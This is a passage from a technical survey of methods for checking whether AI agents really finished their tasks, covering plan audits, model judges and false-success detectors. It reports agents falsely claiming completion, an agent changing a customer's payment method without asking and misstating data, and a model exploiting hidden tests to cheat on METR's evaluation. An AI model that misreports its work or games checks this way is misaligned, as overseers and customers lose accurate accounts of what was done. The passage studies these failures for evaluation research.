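Of the three assumptions, floor enforcement is the easiest to secure, because a developer can inspect and test the code that sets the status. Plan coverage depends on what the planner wrote. Suppose the planner for order 4417 writes three gates:

- *g₁*: order 4417 exists.
- *g₂*: the payment system has a refund record of 60 dollars for it.
- *g₃*: an email to the customer is in the sent folder.

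All three conditions are true on the day of the report, and each gate tests its condition correctly. But the customer doesn't have the money, so the three conditions don't imply the goal. The planner has to add a fourth, that the refund's status is "succeeded", and it will leave this out if it misread "refund" as "refund request".

Deng found failures of this kind with the weakest model in the early tests. In three of seven tasks, the system reported success on wrong work because the plan did not match the goal. In one, the user asked for a program named hello.py with a test file. The planner dropped the dot and wrote gates for hellopy.py, with no gate for the tests. The executor created hellopy.py, every gate passed, and the system reported that it was done.

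In another task, the user asked for a function that evaluates arithmetic expressions and rejects malicious input. The plan described a function that adds two integers, and the executor wrote one. Deng also describes a program that was supposed to reject a list of unsafe file paths. The plan reduced the list to a single check that the program raises an error, and the executor satisfied that check with one line of code.

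Deng then added two audits that compare the plan with the goal before any work starts. The first, a short script that doesn't call a model, checks that every Python file named in the goal also appears in the plan, that the plan mentions tests if the goal does, and that it mentions errors or rejection if the goal requires them. The second is a model judge that reads the goal and the plan, can't use tools, and must answer "PASS" or give a reason for failing the plan. A malformed answer counts as a failure.

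In a rerun of the seven tasks with the weakest model, the script blocked six plans. In a separate rerun, the model judge blocked all seven, including a plan that had no gate to test whether its counter worked with parallel access, as the task required. Neither configuration produced a false success or completed a task. Without the audits, the same model had completed two tasks correctly.

The script establishes only that certain words appear in the plan. It searches step descriptions as well as gates, so a filename in a description is enough, even if no gate tests that file. The word "assert" anywhere in the plan satisfies the requirement for a rejection check. The model judge can detect a missing requirement under different wording, but its verdict is another model judgement, and Deng does not include it in the guarantee.

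### The 3,150-run comparison

In the main experiment, Deng compared Goal-Autopilot with the self-criticism method Reflexion and with StateFlow, which also moves through defined states but doesn't require an executed gate before it reports success. The 70 tasks were 20 small programming problems with common pitfalls and 50 from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. Each system attempted every task five times with each of three models, with a limit of ten minutes per run. Deng used separate tests, which the agents could not see, to check whether the work was correct.

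| Outcome (1,050 runs per system) | Goal-Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported success, work correct | 80 | 92 | 293 |
| Reported success, work wrong | 10 | 85 | 263 |
| Work correct, no success reported | 32 | 199 | 6 |
| Stopped without success | 928 | 674 | 488 |

The false-success rate was 0.95 percent for Goal-Autopilot, 8.10 percent for Reflexion and 25.05 percent for StateFlow. Goal-Autopilot's reports of success were correct 89 percent of the time (80 of 90), compared with about half the time for the other two.

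Goal-Autopilot's false-success rate is low mostly because its audit blocked 866 of the 1,050 runs before the agent took any action. Of the 184 runs that passed the audit, ten (5.4 percent) ended in a false success. Deng attributes the difference from StateFlow to the executed gates, but StateFlow also had no plan audit, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the gates from that of the audit. Three more runs seem to have ended with the status "done" despite failing the hidden tests. Deng counts them as stalls, and counting them as false successes would raise the overall rate to 1.2 percent.

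The results also differ greatly between the two groups of tasks. On the small problems, false-success rates were 1.67 percent for Goal-Autopilot, 2.67 for Reflexion and 3.33 for StateFlow, and the difference between Goal-Autopilot and StateFlow could be due to chance. On the real bug reports, Goal-Autopilot had five false successes in 750 runs and StateFlow had 253. But Goal-Autopilot solved none of these tasks, so all five of its success reports were wrong, despite its low false-success rate.

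All ten false successes came from the strongest of the three models. Deng sees this as evidence that the system works even with weak models, which produced none. It also means the protection was least effective with the model most able to write plausible plans and code. Deng says in one passage that this same model audited the plans, and in another that a smaller one did. If it was the same model, it was judging its own plans in the runs that produced the false successes.

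Goal-Autopilot did not report 32 correct results, a loss that the theorem predicts. In an earlier test, for example, the agent had written a correct program, but time ran out before the system could run the last gate. The audit probably prevented more work from being completed than the gates did. In a smaller test of 35 runs, it blocked seven in which the executor would have produced correct code. Whether this is acceptable depends on the task. For unattended overnight work, a stall that someone can look at in the morning may do much less harm than a wrong change to a product.

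Deng's own test software also made the kind of error that the system is meant to prevent. In the first version of the experiment, the other two designs had a false-success rate of 100 percent because the agent program rejected a command-line option and no model ran. The scripts ignored the error and returned exit code 0, so the test software recorded each run as a claim of success. Deng noticed only because 100 percent was implausible, and then repeated all 2,100 runs.

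### Correct records and broken rules

Even a plan with full coverage of the final state can miss how the agent got there. Cao and colleagues examined this in τ-bench's airline and retail tasks with three models as agents. They took runs that the benchmark had scored as successful and had GPT-5 judge each conversation on six conditions:

- The agent followed the company's rules.
- It described those rules correctly.
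- It did what it said it had done.
- It reported data accurately.
- It respected the customer's wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

They call a run a "corrupt success" if the benchmark accepted it but it broke at least one of these conditions. The share of successes that were corrupt ranged from about 27 percent for GPT-5 to 78 percent for Mistral-Large-3 on the airline tasks. As Advani points out, no run can be both a corrupt success and a false success, because the final state is right in the first and wrong in the second.

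In one case, a customer moved a flight to the next day and asked for the refund on a travel certificate. The booking system rejected the certificate, and the agent switched to the customer's gift card without asking. It had also told the customer that a connecting flight left at 5 pm, when the tool's output showed 11 pm. The database matched the benchmark's expected result, a booking on those flights with that gift card, so the run received full marks.

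In another example, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the account, which showed a regular membership, but then passed the case to a human employee with a note calling the customer a Gold member. The benchmark checked only that the agent had looked up the account and that the database had not changed. The employee could have granted compensation because of that note.

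The researchers read all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed 124 of them. They did not do the same for the runs GPT-5 had cleared, so the number of missed violations is unknown. An incomplete explanation of a rule counts as a violation just as an unauthorised payment does, so the 27 to 78 percent range is not the share of runs that would have harmed someone.

Assertions can catch some of these violations if the code reads the run record as well as the database. A check could require that the payment method in each booking call match the one in the customer's last confirmation, which would have caught the gift card. Another check could compare departure times in the agent's messages with those in the tool output. It is harder to write code that checks whether the agent explained a cancellation rule fairly, so a model judge is more useful for that.

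### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent can also satisfy an assertion by exploiting the test. METR (2026), which measures the capabilities of AI models, saw this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task doesn't allow. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup, though it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

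The result of the evaluation depended on how METR scored these runs. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, its usual method, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving those runs out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR writes that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

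The 11.3-hour and 270-hour figures come from the same runs, so the test results alone could not show which tasks the model had solved, and METR also had to find the cheating. Developers can make cheating harder by keeping the assertions and expected answers outside the agent's environment and running the checks only after the agent has stopped. That would block the two exploits described here, but the agent could not use the results of those checks to correct its work.

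## What does the planner know as a judge, and what should it see?

When assertions can't settle whether a run met its goal, a model has to judge it. The planner is the convenient choice because it already has the request, the steps and the dependencies between them. In the design from Crawford and colleagues, the planner writes its steps as a graph in which each step lists the earlier results it needs. For order 4417, the email depends on the refund, and the refund depends on the order lookup. If the refund fails, a judge can use this graph to infer that the email is now false and needs a correction, while the lookup is still valid. It couldn't infer this from the agent's last message alone.

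The planner can also act on a rejection. In HEART, a system from Jin and colleagues, a verifier returns each failed step to the planner with a diagnosis, and the planner writes a new plan. On ToolBench, a collection of tasks that use more than 16,000 web services, the pass rate rose from 47.6 percent with no new plans to 51.4 percent with up to one, 65.9 percent with up to two and 75.1 percent with up to three. Allowing five added only 0.2 points. These gains reflect both the verdicts and the repairs, because removing the verifier also stopped replanning and returned the pass rate to 47.6 percent. The experiment therefore can't show how often the verdicts were right.

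The same knowledge can also make the planner a worse judge. If it misread the goal, as in the refund request example, it may accept a run that only followed its plan. In Deng's terms, it assumes plan coverage, which the final judgement should test.

### A refund paid in store credit

Suppose the planner for order 4417 misreads "refund" as "store credit", which the customer can spend only in the shop. Many shops offer both, so the mistake is plausible. The planner then writes three steps and states what each should produce.

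| Step | Expected result | Observed result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order 4417 | A paid order for 60 dollars | Order 4417, 60.00, paid by card | Pass |
| Add store credit | The customer's balance rises by 60 dollars | Balance 60.00, previously 0.00, status "succeeded" | Pass |
| Email the customer | A sent message about the credit | "We have added 60 dollars to your store account" | Pass |

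The planner then judges the whole run. The shop asked for a 60-dollar refund and an email to the customer. The customer received 60 dollars of credit and an email about it, but no money back on their card. The planner passes the run because it treats the credit as a refund.

Every tool reply was true. The balance did rise, and the email describes it accurately. A scan that accepts only "succeeded" would pass the run, and so would any assertions the planner wrote from its own plan. In the earlier version of this example, a careful judge could find the word "pending" in the payment reply. Here the replies contain no sign of trouble, because the mistake was in the plan and the executor followed that plan correctly.

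To find the mistake, a judge needs to know what the shop means by "refund" and whether that happened. The judge could get the meaning from the shop's policy, which might state that refunds go back to the original payment method, or from a customer's message asking for the money back on the card. The payment provider's records list no refund for order 4417, so the refund didn't happen.

The judge needs both the policy and the payment records. If the plan was to give store credit, empty payment records would match it and wouldn't change the planner's verdict. A judge that has the policy but sees only "refund of 60 dollars completed" would have no evidence of a problem. The original request may not be enough on its own, since the planner misread "refund" and another model could too, particularly one from the same family.

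Asking the user a question before the work starts would prevent the error. HEART's planner can do this when it judges that it has too little information. But a planner won't ask what "refund" means if it treats its reading of the word as certain.

### What four designs show the judge

Four published designs give the judge very different parts of this information. Crawford and colleagues built their verifier at the car maker BMW in 2024. *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (Hsiao, Roberts and Smith, 2025) presents ProcLLM, which guides an agent through a hierarchy of tasks written by a person or a model. The other two designs are HEART (2026) and *Goal completion critic*, a prompt from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) for judging a robot's work. All four use a separate prompt for the verdict, even if the same model also does the planning.

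| Judge | User's request | Plan | Evidence of the result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW verifier | Yes | No | Final result only | True or false |
| ProcLLM verifier | For some steps | Intended effect of the current step | Files selected for that step | Pass or fail, with an analysis |
| HEART verifier | No | Current step | Tool result and tool description | Pass or fail on four criteria, with a diagnosis |
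| Robot critic | Yes | As far as the log contains it | Full log, with snapshots of the environment | One of three fixed sentences |

The BMW verifier makes a single model call and can't use tools. In one of Crawford and colleagues' examples, a document-editing task, the verifier receives the original document, the edited document and the user's editing rules. This setup suits the task because the edited document is what the user wanted, so the verifier can inspect it directly.

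For a refund, the final result is only a message about the payment. Hiding the partial results keeps the planner's reasoning from influencing the judge, but it also hides the tools' replies. The judge may notice the mistake if the message mentions store credit, but it can't if the message mentions only a completed refund. Crawford and colleagues did not test whether hiding the plan made the verdicts more accurate.

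In ProcLLM, each task has an "effect", a sentence that should be true when the task is complete, and a list of "effect files". The verifier receives only the effect and the contents of those files. Hsiao and colleagues limited the input this way to make verdicts more consistent and to keep the context short for smaller models. Besides the files that the step should have changed, the list often includes the user's request, so that the verifier can compare the result with it.

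The verdict then depends on who chose the files and how well. In the travel-planning tasks, the verifier checks the outbound flight using the agent's notes, the general instructions and the request. It can confirm that the notes contain a flight on the right date, but not that the flight exists, because it doesn't receive the flight search output. For the final check, it receives only the answer and the general instructions. Without the request, it can check the answer's format but not whether the traveller will arrive in the right city.

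The recipe task in the same paper shows how a verifier can accept wrong answers. The agent must name a dish the user can make from a list of ingredients. A database lists the ingredients each dish needs, and the agent can query it through two functions. When the larger general-purpose model, GPT-oss-120b, worked without a task hierarchy, it answered quickly and got all 20 requests wrong. In the published algorithm, a run can end early only if the verifier accepts it, so the verifier must have accepted wrong recipes. A likely reason is that the final check in the published task files includes the answer, the request and the instructions, but not the database's contents.

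HEART's verifier receives the tool's result, the current plan step and the tool's schema, which describes its parameters and return values. It doesn't receive the user's request, although its prompt tells it to check whether the output matches that request and whether the arguments fit the user's original intent. It can only infer the request and the intent from the plan step. Given the step "add 60 dollars of store credit for order 4417", it would find that the call ran, the arguments were consistent and the credit arrived, so it would pass the step. After the last step passes, HEART returns the result to the user without checking the task as a whole, so no check would catch the omission if the planner had left out the email.

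DFKI's robot critic receives the most information: the user's goal and the full log, including the agent's reflections, actions, tool results and snapshots of the environment. Its instructions distinguish actions that can change the world, such as picking up an object, from actions such as speaking. If the agent claims success but the log has no supporting actions or snapshots, the critic should answer that the robot has not yet achieved the goal. It should also accept a run in which the robot did nothing because the goal was already met.

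A critic of this kind would have the best chance of catching the store-credit mistake, because its input would include "refund" in the goal and "store credit" in the tool call. But the log might also contain the planner's explanation of why store credit counts as a refund. The log would not contain the payment provider's records, because no step in the plan queried them, and the critic has no tools to fetch them.

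None of these designs comes with a test comparing the same judge with and without the plan, so the choice still rests on argument. The store-credit case suggests giving the judge the user's original words, any policy that defines them, and the relevant state read through a separate query. The judge doesn't need the plan at this stage, and the plan's assumptions could distort the verdict. If the judge rejects the result, the planner can then use the plan and the dependency graph to decide what to repair.

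### Stating the expected result in advance

The planner's expectations are still useful for checking individual steps, especially if it writes them down before the step runs, because it then can't adjust them to fit the outcome. *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses such expectations to make agents cheaper to run. A ReAct agent normally calls the model once for every action. In this system, the model writes up to five actions at once and adds a short expectation to those with a predictable result.

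Software runs the actions one at a time. After each action, it compares the expectation *ô* with the observation *o* and calculates a consistency score *V(o, ô)*. If the score is above a threshold, it runs the next action. If not, it discards the remaining actions, and the model writes new ones based on the latest observation.

In one simulated science task, the agent tried to put a glass cup in an oven and expected the reply "You move the glass cup to the oven." The actual reply was that the oven wasn't open. An agent without the check went on to switch on the empty oven, wait and inspect it. The agent with the check stopped after the first reply and opened the oven before trying again.

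For text, the score is the similarity between two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. For images, a model that can read pictures judges the match. The software skips the comparison for actions that only gather information, such as opening a drawer to see inside, because their results are unpredictable. The table shows average outcomes across the models that Zhu and colleagues tested in each environment.

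| Environment | Skipped | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 77.6% | 10.3% | 12.0% |
| ScienceWorld (science tasks in text) | 50.3% | 37.8% | 11.9% |
| EB-Habitat (household tasks in images) | 59.0% | 11.7% | 29.3% |

At least half of the actions in each environment therefore had no verdict, and a developer should not count them as passes. The checks still helped. In one comparison in each text environment, the system beat a version that replanned only when the environment reported a failure, by 3.7 points on ALFWorld and 5.2 points on ScienceWorld. Across the three environments, it matched the average performance of agents that chose one action at a time, and its token costs were 29 to 35 percent lower.

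Two graduate students labelled 300 pairs of expectations and observations from each environment. In the text environments, the embedding comparison had a recall of 100 percent, with a precision of 100 percent on ALFWorld and 96.5 percent on ScienceWorld. In the image environment, where the judge was the same model that had chosen the actions, precision was 89.4 percent and recall 87.1 percent.

Based on the published counts, these figures appear to measure how well the judge detected mismatches, not how reliable its passes were. Of the 300 actions in the image sample, 232 had failed and 68 had succeeded. The judge correctly assessed 202 of the failed actions and 44 of the successful ones. Treating every failed action as a mismatch and every successful one as a match reproduces the reported precision and recall exactly. On that assumption, the judge passed 74 actions, of which 30, or 41 percent,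 had failed. A pass from this judge was therefore weak evidence that the action had worked, despite precision and recall of nearly 90 percent.

The judge correctly assessed 87 percent of the failed actions but only 65 percent of the successful ones. Zhu and colleagues explain that a failed action leaves the scene unchanged, so the judge only has to detect that the expected effect is missing. After a successful action, the judge must determine whether the scene changed in the right way. An action that runs without error but has the wrong effect should be particularly hard to judge. For example, if a robot told to pick up a pear picked up an apple, the image would still show it holding a piece of fruit, much as expected.

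On the same reading of the counts, all 24 errors on successful actions were false alarms, in which the judge rejected an action that had worked as intended. The experiment therefore shows that the judge often failed to recognise success, but it doesn't directly measure how often the judge would accept a wrong effect.

The near-perfect results for text may also not carry over to ordinary tools. The text environments reply in fixed phrases, and in one example the agent predicted the reply word for word. A payment service might return "refund of 60 dollars pending" when the agent expected "refund of 60 dollars succeeded". Only one word differs, so an embedding comparison could accept the reply, while an exact comparison of the status field would reject it.

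Even a perfect comparison would pass the store-credit plan, since each observation matched its expectation. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a match doesn't show that the strategy suits the task. The comparison also comes after the action, so it can stop the next step but can't undo an email or a payment that has already been sent.

### What a verdict should contain

If the judge returns only "false", the planner has to guess what went wrong. HEART's verifier instead marks each of its four criteria as passed or failed and adds a diagnosis. The prompt's example is a card number that arrived as text when the tool expected an integer, an error the planner can repair immediately.

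HEART's prompt also forbids the verifier from speculating about failures without evidence in the result or the schema. This should prevent some false rejections, but the prompt has no equivalent rule against passing a criterion without evidence. DFKI's prompt instead treats an unsupported claim of success as a reason to continue. However, its critic can return only one of three fixed sentences, so neither the agent nor a person can see which evidence led to the verdict.

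ProcLLM's prompt requires reasons based on the files, and the agent receives this feedback. The software passes the task if "PASS: TRUE" appears anywhere in the verifier's reply, so a reply such as "I cannot answer PASS: TRUE because the flight is missing" would count as a pass. The verdict should be in a separate field, as with tool output.

A more useful verdict on the store-credit run would look like this:

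| Criterion | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's card has received 60 dollars for order 4417 | Payment provider: no refunds on this order | Not met |
| The customer has received an accurate email about the outcome | Sent folder: message about 60 dollars of store credit | Met |
| The customer agreed to store credit instead | No customer messages in the run record | Cannot tell |

The criteria should come from the request and the shop's policy. If the planner derives them from its plan, the first criterion becomes "the customer has 60 dollars of store credit" and passes. It also helps to set the criteria before the judge sees the result, for the same reason it helps to state an expectation before an action.

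As evidence, the judge should cite a record that software can look up, such as a refund number, a file or a particular tool reply. Software can then reject a verdict that cites a nonexistent record. It can't check whether the judge interpreted the record correctly, but a human reviewer can go straight to the relevant line.

The option to answer "cannot tell" matters most for judges that can't query the environment. Without that option, a judge that lacks the payment records has to guess, and risks a false pass or a second refund. A "cannot tell" answer should also include what information is missing, so the software can run another query or ask someone. For the third criterion in the table, the shop would have to ask the customer.

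## How well can a model judge completion from the record of a run?

A judge that can't query the environment has to infer the result from the run record. Its accuracy depends on what the record shows and on whether the judge checks the agent's claims against that record.

### The final reply or every step

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested both kinds of input at a simulated refund desk. A script handled each request correctly by verifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the policy, confirming that the customer was eligible, issuing the refund or passing the case to a person, and replying. Software then copied runs and added one fault to each copy, such as a skipped eligibility check or a wrong refund amount. This gave 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones, with exact labels. The main judge was Qwen2.5 14B, which is small enough to run on a workstation.

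Four of the six fault types left the reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that read only the request and the reply still flagged 34 to 76 percent of these faults, depending on the type. That looks like partial detection, but the judge's input was identical to its input for the clean run, so it had no way to detect anything. It flagged the clean versions just as often. Mohammadi therefore reports the difference

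Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their clean versions flagged),

which was zero for these faults.

When the same model read every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. When it still saw every step but was asked only about the reply, Δ fell from 1 to 0.69. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, was given the full record and told to check each step. It caught 99 percent of all faults but also flagged every clean run.

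Even the successful judge rarely checked the reply itself. In 50 runs, the software had added one of four invented promises to the reply. The judge flagged one of these promises in all 8 runs that included it, but flagged the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. It might also miss an email that calls a pending refund complete, since that is a similar error.

The faults were simple and the desk followed a fixed procedure, so a perfect score here doesn't carry over to ordinary work. The sample was also small. With no false alarms in 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent. At that rate, if only 5 percent of real runs were faulty, 55 percent of alarms would be correct.

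### How common false success is

Advani measured how often agents falsely report success, then tested whether judges could detect these false reports. The study covers 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, and 1,879 from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps.

On tau2-bench, the final state of the environment determined whether a run had succeeded. Advani used text patterns to sort the 1,730 failed runs by their last message. Phrases such as "has been processed" or "all set" counted as claims of completion, and phrases such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human" counted as admissions of failure. Advani classed the 616 runs with only a claim as false successes, the 753 with only an admission as honest failures, and the 361 with both or neither as ambiguous. Human labels matched the patterns on 91.5 percent of a sample of 200.

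AppWorld agents write "success" or "fail" in a status field, so text patterns are unnecessary. Advani excluded the two agent designs that always wrote "success" and any run that ended without a status. The remaining 1,879 runs had all failed the benchmark's tests.

| Setting | Failed runs | Share that were false successes |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 393 | 45% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 895 | 47% |
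| tau2-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% |

The share also varied widely between models, from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking on tau2-bench, and from 67 to 89 percent on AppWorld. Extended reasoning didn't help the Qwen model. It tended to explain why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the system and see whether the fix worked. Advani suggests this independent check may reduce false claims of success, but presents this only as a hypothesis because the evidence comes from one domain with 15 false successes.

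These figures are all shares of failed runs. Anyone reading a success report needs to know how often such reports are false, which also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Agents on tau2-bench succeeded in 8,146 runs, so false successes were only 6 percent of all runs. On AppWorld, according to the published counts, the two designs in the study reported success 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those reports (71 percent) were false.

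### Judges against trained detectors

Advani scored the judges by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, that is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. If a judge gives two false successes scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and two true successes scores of 0.6 and 0.2, the false success scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

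GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini judged a tau2-bench sample with about 95 false and 105 true successes. Each was tested with five prompts. Three prompts differed in what they showed the judge: the full record, the record without its last message, or only the user's requests and the tool calls and results. The other two added a checklist or told the judge to go through the run turn by turn.

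Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, scoring 0.64 without the last message and 0.58 with the full record. Most other combinations scored between 0.48 and 0.58, and with a sample this small, differences of a few hundredths could be chance. Three of the judges also received the benchmark's task specification, including the expected actions, but the best of them reached only 0.63. This is surprising, because comparing the expected actions with the actual tool calls should reveal many of the failures.

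Advani's explanation is that judges treat confident closing language as evidence. Three judges gave runs that ended with a claim of completion a failure score 0.27 to 0.36 lower, on average, than runs that ended with an admission of failure. Some of that gap is reasonable, because an agent that says it failed usually did. In a small test that isolates the effect better, GPT-4o took failed runs in which the agent had admitted failure, rewrote the last message to claim success, and left the tool calls unchanged. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs. The closing message alone can therefore change a verdict, though in most of these runs it didn't.

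Advani also trained simple detectors on labelled runs. On tau2-bench, they count words and pairs of words in the agent's messages and learn which ones are more common in false successes. On AppWorld, they do the same with the names of the agent's API calls. In a typical false success on AppWorld, the agent read data such as a list of payment cards or past transactions and reported completion without making the calls that would have changed anything. On tasks not in the training data, the main detector reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

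To show what this means in practice, Advani supposed that people could review the 10 percent of tau2-bench runs that looked most suspicious.

| Method | False successes caught (recall) | Flagged runs that were false successes (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 72% | 50% |
| Best judge | 13% | 58% |

The two rows appear to come from different mixes of runs. The share of false successes in a sample equals the flag rate times precision, divided by recall, which gives about 7 percent for the detector's sample and 45 percent for the judge's. The judge's precision of 58 percent is therefore not much better than the 45 percent expected from flagging runs at random. Interpolating from Advani's results at other flag rates suggests that, on the detector's mix of runs, the judge would catch roughly 16 percent of false successes with a precision of about 11 percent.

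The detector is still clearly better, but its 72 percent may be optimistic. Its recall and precision at the published flag rates imply an AUROC above 0.9. The detector scored 0.94 when it had trained on other runs of the same tasks but 0.83 on new tasks, so the 72 percent may come from the easier test.

### How far these results reach

Text patterns produced the tau2-bench labels, so a detector that reads the same text could relearn those patterns. Advani trained a detector without the last message and it still reached 0.92, so most of the signal must be in the rest of the record.

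A more practical problem is that the detectors depend on the vocabulary of one domain. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, their AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, little better than the best judge. Adding 100 labelled runs of each class from the new domain raised the simplest detector's AUROC to 0.83. A team that wants such a detector therefore first needs labelled failures from its own agent, and to get them it has to check the environment state or have a person investigate.

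The AppWorld test of judges can't show how often they accept failed work. The sample consisted of 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, with no true successes, so the right answer to whether the agent had completed its task was always "no". The best AUROC was 0.54, from GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored as low as 0.27. But a judge that answered "no" to all 200 with equal confidence would have made no mistakes and scored 0.5, because the AUROC here measures which failures a judge found more obvious. The judges also saw only the list of calls, without the replies.

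The AppWorld agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, so the 76 percent share is weak evidence about current agents. The tau2-bench agents are much more recent, but the judges are not the strongest models of late 2026. The newest judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

### Better results on phone screenshots

Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks much more capable as a judge in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark contains 931 runs of agents that operate Android phones, of which human annotators labelled 492 as successes and 439 as failures. Six judging methods, each tested with five models, agreed with these labels on 76 to 91 percent of runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreement ranged from 78 to 87 percent. The best result, 90.9 percent, came from Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt that listed the agent's actions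 alongside 48 screenshots from the run. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 88.4 percent of runs before they discussed their differences.

The phone judges had an easier task. A screenshot often shows the state directly, such as whether an alarm is switched on, while a customer-service record contains only messages and tool replies. The phone failures could also include runs in which the agent got stuck or gave up, which are easy to recognise, whereas Advani's main test kept only failures in which the agent claimed success.

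The labels also differ, because the annotators worked from the same kind of record as the judges. Both could miss a failure that left no trace on the screen. The 91 percent measures agreement with a person who reads the record, so the true error rate could be higher than that figure suggests.

Wei and colleagues attributed their model judge's weaker results partly to how little of the run it was shown. The phone judges also did better with more of the record. A method that showed the judge only the last screen was right on 76 to 84 percent of runs, depending on the model, compared with 85 to 91 percent for the simple prompt with 48 screenshots. Image quality also mattered, as 16 sharper screenshots gave slightly better results than 48 blurred ones at about the same cost.

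Overall accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error a model tends to make. Wang and colleagues found that, on the runs nearly every method got wrong, one model mostly rejected successful work while another mostly accepted failed work. Even if two such models are equally accurate, the one with fewer false passes is the better choice for a developer who needs to know whether an agent has finished.

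### Agreement bias

Models judging a run more often accept failed work than reject successful work. Andrade, Cha and colleagues call this agreement bias in *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025). They gave model judges the screenshots and actions from about 1,300 runs on VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks, and OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. Most of the 14 model configurations accepted at least 90 percent of the successful runs, but many also accepted about half of the failed ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rejected only 34 percent of the failed runs.

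In one kind of task, the user wants the cheapest product with a certain feature. The agent searches for the product and adds the first result to the cart. It never sorts by price or checks out, but the judge accepts the run. Andrade and colleagues found that judges often wrote reasoning that justified what the agent had done, so asking for that reasoning explicitly helped little. A majority vote over several verdicts also helped little, because most verdicts had the same bias. The bias appeared even when the judge and the agent came from different model families.

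Their remedy, Self-Grounded Verification, has the judge describe success before it sees the run. Let *q* be the task, *s₀* the first screenshot, *τ* the complete run and *r* the verdict. An ordinary judge draws its verdict from

*P(r | q, τ)*.

Self-Grounded Verification uses the same model twice. It first generates a description *k* of what a good run should contain, then uses *k* to judge the run:

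*k ~ P(k | q, s₀)*, then *r ~ P(r | q, τ, k)*.

Writing *k* first serves the same purpose as stating an expectation before an action. For order 4417, the judge might write that the payment record should show a completed refund to the customer's card. It is then less likely to overlook the word "pending". But the judge bases *k* on its own reading of the request, so if it takes "refund" to mean store credit, it will write the wrong standard.

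The table shows the results for four of the models, without and then with the first step.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96 → 92% | 40 → 65% | 60 → 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 → 88% | 55 → 76% | 68 → 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 → 87% | 64 → 78% | 74 → 81% |
| GPT-5 | 86 → 85% | 78 → 87% | 81 → 86% |

GPT-4.1 mini improved the most, with the share of failures it rejected rising by 25 points and its accuracy by 14. GPT-5 was already much less biased, which suggests that newer judges may need the method less. But the bias was worse on runs from stronger agents, so it may not shrink much with better judges if agents improve too.

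Even after these gains, a pass can be weak evidence that the agent succeeded. The OSWorld agent succeeded in 22 percent of its runs. With extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 95 percent of the successful runs and rejected 73 percent of the failed ones. In 100 runs, that means about 21 correct passes and 21 false ones. With Self-Grounded Verification, it passed 91 percent of the successes and rejected 86 percent of the failures. That means about 20 correct passes and 11 false ones, so more than a third of the passes were still wrong.

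The stricter judge also rejects more successful runs. In one comparison on VisualWebArena, the share of successful runs it accepted fell from 90 to 84 percent. Some of these rejections are defensible. If an agent asked to buy the cheapest item buys the first search result, and it happens to be the cheapest, the benchmark counts a success. The stricter judge rejects the run because the agent couldn't have known this without comparing prices. A developer testing whether the agent is reliable has good reason to reject the run too, although a user who only wants the cheapest item loses nothing by accepting it.

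A false rejection does harm if it makes the agent undo correct work. Andrade and colleagues also let the judge give feedback while the VisualWebArena agent was working. The ordinary judge raised the success rate from 45 to 46 percent. Self-Grounded Verification raised it to 54 percent but used 2.2 times the agent's original tokens. This stricter judge wrongly rejected work in 7.4 percent of tasks. In most of these the agent still succeeded, often after an extra check, but in 0.8 percent of all tasks the judge's feedback turned a success into a failure.

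### Tracing claims through the record

Self-Grounded Verification gives the judge a standard for the whole task. Another approach checks whether each statement in the run has support. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), Jia, Huang and colleagues, mostly from the data company Snowflake, divide the work among several judges, each with its own prompt. "GPA" stands for goal, plan and action. Separate judges assess, for example, whether the plan was good, whether the agent followed it and whether it used its tools correctly.

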